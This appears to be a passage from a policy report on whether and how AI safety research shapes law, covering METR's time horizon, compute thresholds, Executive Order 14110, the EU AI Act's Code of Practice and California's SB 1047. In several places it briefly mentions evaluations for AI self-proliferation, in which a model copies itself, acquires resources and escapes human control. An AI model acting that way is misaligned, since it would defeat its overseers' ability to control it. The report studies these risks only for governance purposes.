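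The result also depends on how much the teams mind losing, measured by *e*, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). In the blind race, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(2*e*). In the open race, the leader chooses its lead divided by *e*. Both levels are capped at 1. If *e* is 0.5, the blind race carries no risk, while the open race carries an average risk of 42%. Making the teams less hostile would therefore reduce the danger in either race. A reader who doubts the assumptions can change them and see what happens, which is the benefit Powell claimed for formal models.

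There is little sign that governments have used the result, and no law or national strategy is known to rest on it, even though it bears on their decisions about how much AI developers should disclose about what their systems can do. Governments have mostly moved towards more disclosure. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the model, since a company can report to a regulator in confidence without telling its rivals.

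The broader worry about racing has spread further. Bostrom retold the model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which had far more readers than the original paper. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The charter contains the same concern as the paper but not its distinctive finding about information, and people worried about arms races long before either was written. The charter is therefore at most weak evidence of conceptual use, and by a company rather than a government.

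### Proofs of safety and ARIA's programme

Other researchers want to use mathematics on the AI systems themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers should prove that a system meets a safety requirement, because tests can only show that it has behaved well so far. Their approach has three parts, which are easiest to see for an AI system that helps to run an electricity grid:

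- A world model describes mathematically how the power lines and generators respond to what the system does.
- A safety specification states what must not happen, for example that no line may carry more than its rated load.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification, or will fail to meet it with no more than a stated probability, if the world model is correct.

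The last condition is the weak point, because the proof no longer applies if a storm brings down lines that the model assumed would hold. The specification is also a problem. Engineers can write down the limit on a power line, but nobody knows how to define harm mathematically for everything a general-purpose chatbot might be asked to do.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious and risky research, put £59 million into a programme of this kind called Safeguarded AI. The programme covers mathematical tools for describing the world, AI that can help produce the proofs, and applications in limited settings such as energy networks. The work is still research, and nobody has produced such a guarantee for a frontier model. The British government relies on testing to judge what those models can do.

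This is a real decision to spend public money on formal work, and no such decision can be attributed to the race model. But Dalrymple designed the programme as one of ARIA's programme directors, whom the agency hires to choose a direction and fund it. ARIA had published his case for the programme before the 2024 paper appeared. The idea therefore entered government through someone with a budget, and nobody had to win over a minister with a theorem. The decision also didn't require any AI company to change its behaviour, so there was less to oppose.

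### METR's time horizon

The 50% time horizon, a measure produced by the research non-profit METR, has reached a much wider audience. It measures the length of task an AI model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR times people doing tasks, mostly in software, then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

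A simple version of the curve is P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of one hour, model A with a *k* of 1 and model B with a *k* of 2.

| Time a person needs | Model A's chance of success | Model B's chance of success |
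|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

Two models with the same headline figure can differ a good deal in reliability. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes for model A and 30 minutes for model B, and the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds for A and six minutes for B.

The figure an official needs depends on her problem. A hospital that wants to use a model without supervision needs a high success rate, but a criminal who can keep trying doesn't need one. If he gives model A a four-hour task five times and the attempts are independent, he has a 67% chance of at least one success.

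Official bodies have used the measure widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* told governments that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The UN panel's preliminary report said that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.

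The UN panel's wording is imprecise because METR measures how long tasks take people, which is related to complexity but not the same. A clerk may need a day to copy out a long list, far longer than the ten minutes a mathematician may need for a subtle proof. The range of growth rates is also wider than it looks, because over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 64.

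The measure became less reliable in 2026 as models improved. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, faster than the UN panel's range, compared with about seven months since 2019. In March, METR corrected a modelling assumption and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR can't estimate a model's horizon accurately if the model succeeds at nearly every task. The UN panel published its report in July, after that warning.

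The time-horizon measure came before the official figures, which closely resemble it, and official bodies have used it to explain how fast AI is improving. This is good evidence of conceptual use. There is no comparable evidence that the measure changed a particular decision, and no known law uses a time horizon to trigger legal duties.

### Proof, a plain number or a good messenger

Proof explains little of the uptake in these cases. The race model has a proof, yet governments seem to have ignored its main result. ARIA funded work on proofs, but the proposer's position inside the agency explains this more convincingly than the appeal of mathematics to officials. The CIA's forecasting program was formal too, and its users got a forecast they could compare with their own.

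METR's figure owes a lot of its influence to being a plain number. An official can repeat it after one reading and compare it with last year's. The mathematical curve behind it doesn't seem to have bothered anyone. But METR also had advantages that have little to do with presentation. It measured real systems, while the race model describes imaginary teams, and it updated its results as new models appeared. Bengio probably helped too, since he had a leading role in both of the international assessments that used the figure.

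Four cases that differ in so many ways can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by keeping the finding constant and changing how officials receive it. Take the claim that sharing information can make a close race more dangerous. Researchers would send every participant a one-page brief on it and vary three things at random:

- Half the briefs would rest the claim on a formal model with a proof attached, and half would give the same reasoning in ordinary language.
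- Half would include a summary figure, such as the rise in risk from 50% to 67%, and half would describe the change in words.
- Half would come from an adviser whom the official already knows, and half from an academic she has never met.

Each official would then write a recommendation on whether developers should disclose their capabilities to one another. Judges who did not know which brief the official had read would record whether the official used the finding and understood its limits. Understanding needs its own measure because a plain number might lead more officials to use the finding and also more to misunderstand it. They might, for example, take "67%" for a forecast about real companies.

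The experiment would need about 1,200 participants to detect a difference of roughly seven percentage points between versions of a brief, assuming about 30% of officials given the less effective version used the finding. At the 8% response rate of the 2022 survey, the researchers would have to contact 15,000 officials. With 291 participants, they could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, and might miss a smaller effect that still mattered.

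## Do officials act on research when they are given it?

The quickest way to find out whether officials use research is to count how often policy documents cite it. The company Overton keeps a database of these documents from governments, international organisations, think tanks and campaign groups. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) searched the documents' reference lists for 18.3 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019. Only 3.9% were cited, and the share varied widely between fields.

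| Field | Share cited in at least one policy document |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% |
| Life and earth sciences | 6.0% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.7% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.6% |

The data stop in June 2020. According to Overton's blog, the study came out of a workshop that year, and a later study by Pinheiro and others, using a different index of publications, found 5.8%.

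No comparable figure seems to exist for AI safety, and the same method would probably understate the field's influence. Policy documents often cite research years after it is published. By mid-2020, they had cited 6.5% of publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019, and most AI safety papers are recent. Computer scientists also publish much of their work at conferences, and policy documents had cited only about 0.4% of conference papers, compared with 4.4% of journal articles. The method would also miss a web page such as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, even if many officials quoted it.

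Review articles had the highest rate, at just over 8%. This fits the idea that officials prefer summaries of the evidence to single studies, though researchers also tend to write reviews on subjects that already attract a lot of attention.

### What a citation leaves out

Officials can cite research that changed nothing and act on research they never cite, as in the invented case of the 72-hour reporting duty. The 3.9% also includes papers that only a think tank has cited, which officials may never have seen. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports that only 7.7% of the policy documents in the Overton database contain any scholarly references.

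*Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (Mokarrama and Alhoori, 2025) reviews several studies of how policy documents use the research they cite. Yu and colleagues examined 885 policy documents and found that about a third of the mentions of research summarised findings and another third supported a claim about policy. Zardo and Collie found that every reference in a set of Australian documents on injury compensation supported the policy. We can't tell from those references whether the papers persuaded the drafters or the drafters chose them after the decision.

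*The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) examines whether policy documents that cite physics papers get more citations from other policy documents. Policy documents drew heavily on broad, interdisciplinary physics, but those that cited it were not significantly more influential by this measure. Documents that cited geophysics were about 24% more influential, which Lee and Yoon think probably reflects the political importance of climate change. However, these citations measure only attention from other policy writers, which may not affect what officials decide.

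### Republicans, Democrats and the science they cite

Citations are more useful for comparing groups that produce the same kind of document. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared 49,345 reports and hearing documents from committees of the US Congress and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times more likely to cite science than those from right-leaning ones.

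Committees deal with different subjects, so comparing the same committee over time works better. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents cited science an average of 196 more times in the next two-year term.

The parties also cite different papers. Among papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, both parties had cited 31%. If party made no difference, the figure would have been about 59%. Different agendas explain only part of this, because the gap remained when Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains and loses income, while a right-leaning one cited almost only research on lost jobs. Of the 62 papers they cited, only one appeared in both documents.

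Some of the gap between the parties in Congress may come from the choice of witnesses. The gap was widest in the hearing documents, which are mainly transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. The majority party invites most of the witnesses, so the figures partly reflect which experts each party wants to hear, and members may not have read any of the papers.

Whether officials act on research may also depend on how much they trust scientists. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. About 96% of the Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans. But Furnas and colleagues warn that citing less science does not mean using less evidence. They add that American scientists are mostly Democrats and may study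 questions that Democratic politicians find more useful.

A follow-up looked at papers that both parties had cited. These made up 6.7% of 191,244 papers, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that they were also exceptionally influential among scientists. This is somewhat encouraging for people who expect scientific standing to earn authority, although a famous paper collects more citations of every kind and so is more likely to get at least one from each party.

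The results suggest that legitimating use, in which people cite research to support a position they already hold, is common, at least in documents written to win an argument. They can't show whether any of these politicians would have acted differently without the papers. To find that out, someone has to give research to some officials and not to others, then compare what they do.

### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

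In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether officials act on research, using experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they offered mayors and other local officials the results of studies that measured the effects of policies. The officials were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs when they learned them. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests that they cared about the quality of the evidence. On average, they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, although a policy that works in a rich country may not work in Brazil.

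Another experiment measured what municipalities did. Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research on sending taxpayers a letter reminding them to pay, which is simple and works. Columbia Business School describes an information session with a presentation and a printed brief to take home. The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later whether the municipalities were sending reminders. They estimate that the information made a municipality ten percentage points more likely to do so, which the business school describes as a 33% increase.

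Together, the two figures imply that about 30% of the municipalities would have sent reminders without the session and about 40% did so after it. Of every 100 mayors who attended, roughly:

- 60 did not use the letters.
- 30 used them but would have done so anyway.
- 10 used them because of the session.

If all 40 mayors who used the letters had credited the researchers, 30 would have been wrong. So a minister's thanks or a citation is weak evidence that research changed a decision, even when the minister is sincere.

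The result is still impressive for one session and a brief. Some of these mayors lacked information and acted when they got it. Because chance determined who heard about the letters, the result is also some of the best evidence against the claim that officials use research only to defend what they have already decided.

### American cities that ignored their own trials

Officials in another study had much better evidence but mostly did not act on it. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people. A city might send some residents a reworded letter about an unpaid bill and compare their payments with those of residents who got the old one. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) later found that the cities had adopted the tested changes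 from about 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, quotes a 25% adoption rate for changes that seemed to make things worse.

The best predictor of whether a city kept a change was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent, which made adoption much more likely than if the message was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia rather than the yearly cost of printing and posting a new letter, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. A department that already sends a letter every spring will send the new version next spring unless somebody stops it, whereas somebody has to remember a new message, take charge of it and fit it into the year's work.

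The trials randomised which residents got which message, but not whether a city altered an old letter or wrote a new one, so departments that altered an old letter may have cared more about the subject. With only 73 trials, the study could also have missed a modest effect of strong evidence.

Even so, this result fits poorly with all four views of influence. The cities had chosen the questions, so the research started from officials' decisions. The evidence came from randomised trials on the cities' own residents, which are about as rigorous as policy evidence gets, and city staff had worked directly with the experts. Powerful interests probably didn't care how a city worded its letters. Researchers and officials who predicted the results expected cities to adopt more of the changes, and to give more attention to the evidence, than the cities did. Both groups seem to underestimate how much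 work remains after an official has agreed that something is a good idea.

### Emails to state legislators about AI

At least one experiment has tested how legislators respond to information about AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Each office got a randomly chosen message. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave facts and expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the message emphasized economic competition or ethics.

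*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) measured whether anyone in an official's office clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar on AI. Expert information raised this engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective, and whether a message focused on economics or ethics made no difference either.

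These are relative increases, and clicking is a very small act. If 5% of offices responded to the control message, for example, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%. A click shows only that a legislator or an assistant was curious. The experiment can help a researcher decide how to begin an email, but it didn't measure whether the information changed anyone's beliefs or the content of a bill.

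Offices responded more in better-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, see a dilemma because the legislatures that most need outside information are the least able to take it in.

The same researchers used a follow-up email to ask legislators whom they would listen to on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislators, about 2% of those who received the email. The survey listed seven groups, including companies, the public and the federal government. On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked academics and think tanks second on average, and Republicans ranked them third. On more specific questions, both parties ranked academics second for ethical and social issues and third for security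 and economic competition. Legislators who answer an academic survey about AI probably think better of academics than those who don't, so academics may rank lower among legislators as a whole.

Two Colorado laws may illustrate this. In 2021 the state passed a law on insurers' use of AI on a party-line vote. Insurers and business groups opposed the bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it attracted more Republican votes even though it was stricter in some ways. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped. But only two witnesses testified against the 2022 bill, while the opponents in 2021 included ten insurance associations, so weaker opposition could explain the result just as well.

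### From reminder letters to AI rules

The ten-point effect in Brazil is probably too high as a forecast for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. A reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one without asking anybody, and trials had already shown that it works. A testing law would cost developers money, need a majority in a legislature, and face well-funded opponents, and no trial has tested whether it prevents harm.

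Legislators know less about AI than mayors know about collecting taxes, so research might change their beliefs more. The email experiment fits this idea, since offices in states with less AI experience were more responsive. But a convinced legislator can't act as quickly as a convinced mayor, who can send the letters next month. The legislator still has to persuade colleagues to accept the cost to companies in their districts.

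Officials may also find AI safety research harder to judge. The mayors could give more weight to larger studies, but much AI safety research consists of arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, or tests of models that will soon be out of date. Officials can't judge such work by its sample size, so they may have to rely more on who wrote it and which party seems to like the authors.

Some parts of AI policy do resemble the reminder letters. A state agency might add a question about AI to the form on which companies already report computer break-ins, or a government department might change a clause in its standard software contract. These changes are cheap and few people would oppose them. The experience of the American cities suggests they would also last longer than a new reporting scheme with its own office and forms. Such changes would be a modest use of research on catastrophic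 risk, but they might give officials some of the incident data that Casper and colleagues want.

### An experiment on AI bills

Researchers could test how far these results transfer by offering help with real AI bills. Zelizer (2018) set a precedent for this method in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* by randomly assigning state legislators to receive policy research about pending proposals.

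For AI, the researchers would assign each bill to one of three groups by lottery. Sponsors of bills in the first group would get a briefing on a cheap measure, such as a standard form for reporting AI incidents to an existing agency. Those in the second would get a briefing on a costly measure, such as independent testing before a developer releases a frontier model. Those in the third would get no briefing until the session ended. The same people would give both kinds of briefing, at the same length, and would be available to answer questions while the legislature considered the bill. The researchers could not brief every office, so a lottery would be a fair way to choose.

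Each briefing would include a definition that a drafter would be unlikely to invent. After the legislative session, readers who did not know which briefing each bill's sponsors had received would look for both measures and both definitions in the final texts. They would also record whether each bill passed, since sponsors can add almost anything to a bill that has no chance of passing. Sponsors would answer a short questionnaire before and after the briefing to show whether their beliefs had changed.

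Suppose each measure would appear in 10% of bills without a briefing. The experiment would need about 600 bills to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 20%, and about 1,000 to show that a briefing works for the cheap measure but not for the costly one. American states introduced only about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. They have introduced many more since, but the experiment might still have to run for several sessions. The researchers would also have to keep sponsors from passing the briefings on to colleagues in other groups.

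The questionnaire would help settle the dispute over political will. If both briefings changed sponsors' beliefs but only the cheap measure got into their bills, something other than ignorance would be the main obstacle to costly rules, and more briefings would do little to remove it. If the costly measure got in nearly as often, many legislators would have been willing to act all along but needed somebody to explain what to write. If sponsors believed the briefing and liked the measure but still left it out, even when it cost almost nothing, researchers would have to look at what happens in a legislator's office after they leave.

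## How AI safety proposals became law

Governments have written several AI safety proposals into law since 2023. Three of them can be traced from start to finish through papers, drafts and statutes: a threshold on training computation, tests for dangerous capabilities combined with safety frameworks, and California's rules for frontier models. This section applies the four tests of influence to each.

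### Why computation made a convenient trigger

A law on dangerous AI models has to say which models it covers, preferably before anyone builds them. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than 20 colleagues from universities, non-profits and AI companies addressed this problem in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They conceded that nobody could rigorously predict whether a planned model would be dangerous. An appendix lists possible legal definitions without recommending one. The simplest covers any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations. Another covers any model likely to outperform the best models known to be safe. That definition would keep up with the technology, but a regulator would have to judge whether a new algorithm or dataset mattered more than the size of the training run.

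In May 2024, Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence of regulating models by the amount of computation used to train them, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More computation tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, which tends to make it more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each of these links is loose, so they call computation a very crude proxy for risk. But the figure is available before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. A company that cuts computation to escape the law will usually end up with a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford enough computation to reach it.

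Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine. Tests of those models should then determine the safeguards. European law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

The usual estimate of training computation needs only three numbers:

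computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

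6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of about that size would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion. The computation used to train the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes roughly 20 months to grow from the EU's threshold to the American one.

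### The reporting line in the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counts 150 requirements in the order, which also covered subjects such as AI in critical infrastructure. The main duties for frontier models are in section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report:

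- their training plans, and how they protect the training process from attack;
- who holds the weights (the parameters of the trained model), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company did in response.

The department was to decide which models the duties covered and keep the definition up to date. Until then, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

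The 10^26 figure appears in both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the order. Anderljung and colleagues revised their paper in November, after the order, so only the July version can count as evidence that the research came first. The match is also weaker evidence than it seems. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and 10^26 is the next power of ten. Officials who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one could have chosen it without reading any research. The order's 10^23 threshold for biological models is a less obvious number, so a match there would be stronger evidence, but the paper's list of options has no counterpart to it.

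The order credits no researchers, but other evidence suggests that RAND influenced it. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, presented *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the order. A year later Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. He also repeated Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz was attacking the order as a plan to control speech, so he had reason to exaggerate RAND's part, but RAND agrees that its experts helped.

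Even without the researchers, the White House would probably have demanded reports from developers, since it had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July 2023. But the order might have defined its scope more vaguely, and companies would have argued about who had to report. This looks like instrumental use of research to supply one technical detail of a policy that officials already wanted. That detail, a compute threshold, was also easy to accept. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that both AI companies and scholars had supported such a threshold, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it.

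### The lower line in the EU AI Act

The EU had a harder time agreeing on its threshold. According to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*, members of the European Parliament walked out of a meeting in November 2023 after member states asked to exempt foundation models, the large models that other products build on. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* reports that France and Germany feared for their own AI companies. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December after a final session that lasted 37 hours, according to Breton's *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

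The negotiators of the EU AI Act compromised on two tiers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that a model above this threshold does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users.

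The Commission said the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the frontier models of the day, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It also said that negotiators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would exceed it. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) objected the next day that the threshold was too high, because he knew of only one model that certainly exceeded it and perhaps two or three others that might.

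The EU AI Act's Recital 111 calls training computation one of the "relevant approximations" for what a model can do, and sets an "initial threshold". Heim and Koessler make a very similar argument, but their paper appeared five months after the political deal, so they were partly explaining and defending a choice that lawmakers had already made. Earlier papers had introduced the general idea, so research may well have suggested the measure, but the evidence that it determined the specific number the EU chose is much weaker.

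### Criticisms of the measure and its present standing

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She questioned computation as a proxy for risk and warned that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler think she underrates the thresholds' usefulness as a filter, but they accept that the link between computation and risk will weaken as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 10^25 in 2025, and a fixed American threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

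DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a real example of the problem. Its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token). The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model competed with some of the best in the world.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can equal a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation, while the extra training usually uses about 1% as much computation as the original run. They would leave this extra training out of the total because it is small and developers repeat it many times, but the EU's Recital 111 includes it. The EU's approach looks better now that developers use far more computation in later stages of training, although it makes the total harder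 to calculate.

Regulators could respond to these criticisms by lowering the threshold to account for better algorithms, or by raising it if models above it turn out to be harmless or if cheaper chips bring many small companies within its scope. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. A threshold above the current frontier covers only future models whose abilities are hard to predict, while one below it is the most cautious choice but may burden developers needlessly. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as newer models did better on standard tests, but neither the order nor the AI Act adopted one.

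Compute thresholds remain in law largely because they are easy to apply, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) identifies as the main reason for their use. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is still in force. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that use 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, after a draft had proposed 10^22 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

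In the United States, the federal reporting duty ended when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 instead uses classified tests of cyber abilities to identify the models it covers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This moves federal policy towards capability tests, which Heim and Koessler regard as a better guide to risk than computation. But participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licences.

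### From dangerous-capability tests to safety frameworks

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from other companies, universities and non-profits developed the idea of testing for specific dangers in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They listed nine abilities that developers should test for, including cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", in which a model copies itself and escapes human control. They also wanted developers to test whether a model would tend to use such abilities harmfully. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security.

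Until official guidance was ready, Biden's order required developers to report any red-team results on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last subject is good evidence of influence because few people outside AI safety were worrying about self-replicating models in 2023, whereas security officials would have worried about biological weapons without AI researchers. METR, then called ARC Evals, had already examined an early version of GPT-4 for signs that it could copy itself and acquire resources. Self-replication had also appeared in the companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, so the concern probably reached the order partly through them.

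Governments then began doing the testing themselves. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that evaluations were central to all three and that none had regulatory powers. The British institute had a budget of about £100 million until 2030, and the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. Critics worried that the institutes' close relationship with industry might make them less impartial.

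In September 2023 ARC Evals proposed that each developer adopt a "responsible scaling policy", an early form of safety framework that would set out how the company would respond to test results and when it had to stop until it had better protections. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier and thanked ARC Evals for its help. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

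Governments encouraged AI companies to adopt safety policies before any government required them. The British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. These promises had no legal force, but they gave lawmakers a text that most large developers had already accepted.

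### What changed in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't say how to conduct them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), general-purpose AI entered the negotiations late, so the provisions remained vague, and the usual process for technical standards was too slow to fill the gaps. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. Following the resulting Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

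The Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Most came from universities and research institutes, and several had previously proposed rules for frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on governance, and Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency.

About 1,000 participants could comment on drafts published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version in July 2025. Two of the changes show what the argument was about:

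- **Which risks developers must assess.** The first draft put large-scale discrimination on the same list as cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could consider. Civil-society groups and some of the members of parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final version names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets out a process for identifying others, including threats to fundamental rights.
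- **Who does the testing.** The second draft called for independent experts to assess a model before release. The final version keeps outside evaluators, but makes an exception for models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

Developers pressed for lighter duties, and Meta and Google publicly criticised the drafts in early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers got separate workshops with the chairs while other participants had less access. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry shaped the Code to a significant extent and that it leaves companies considerable discretion. The exceptions for outside testing fit this account, but evaluators were scarce, so the chairs could also have added the second exception for practical reasons. Meta evidently did not get everything it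 wanted, since it refused to sign the final version.

Timing, matching text and credit all suggest that the research influenced the Code. The research on evaluations came two years earlier, and the Code's first commitment calls for each developer to have a safety and security framework with risk tiers based on what its models can do, much as ARC Evals had proposed. The Commission credited the researchers by putting them in charge of the drafting. It is less clear that the outcome would have been different without them. Lawmakers had already required evaluations and risk reduction, so some code would have been written anyway, perhaps one modelled on product-safety rules. The researchers' influence was greatest over the Code's form. Companies also helped by publishing their own frameworks, which showed that the idea was workable and made it hard for them to call it unreasonable.

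### The veto of SB 1047

California first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety was among its sponsors. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and allowed the state to sue them if they broke the rules.

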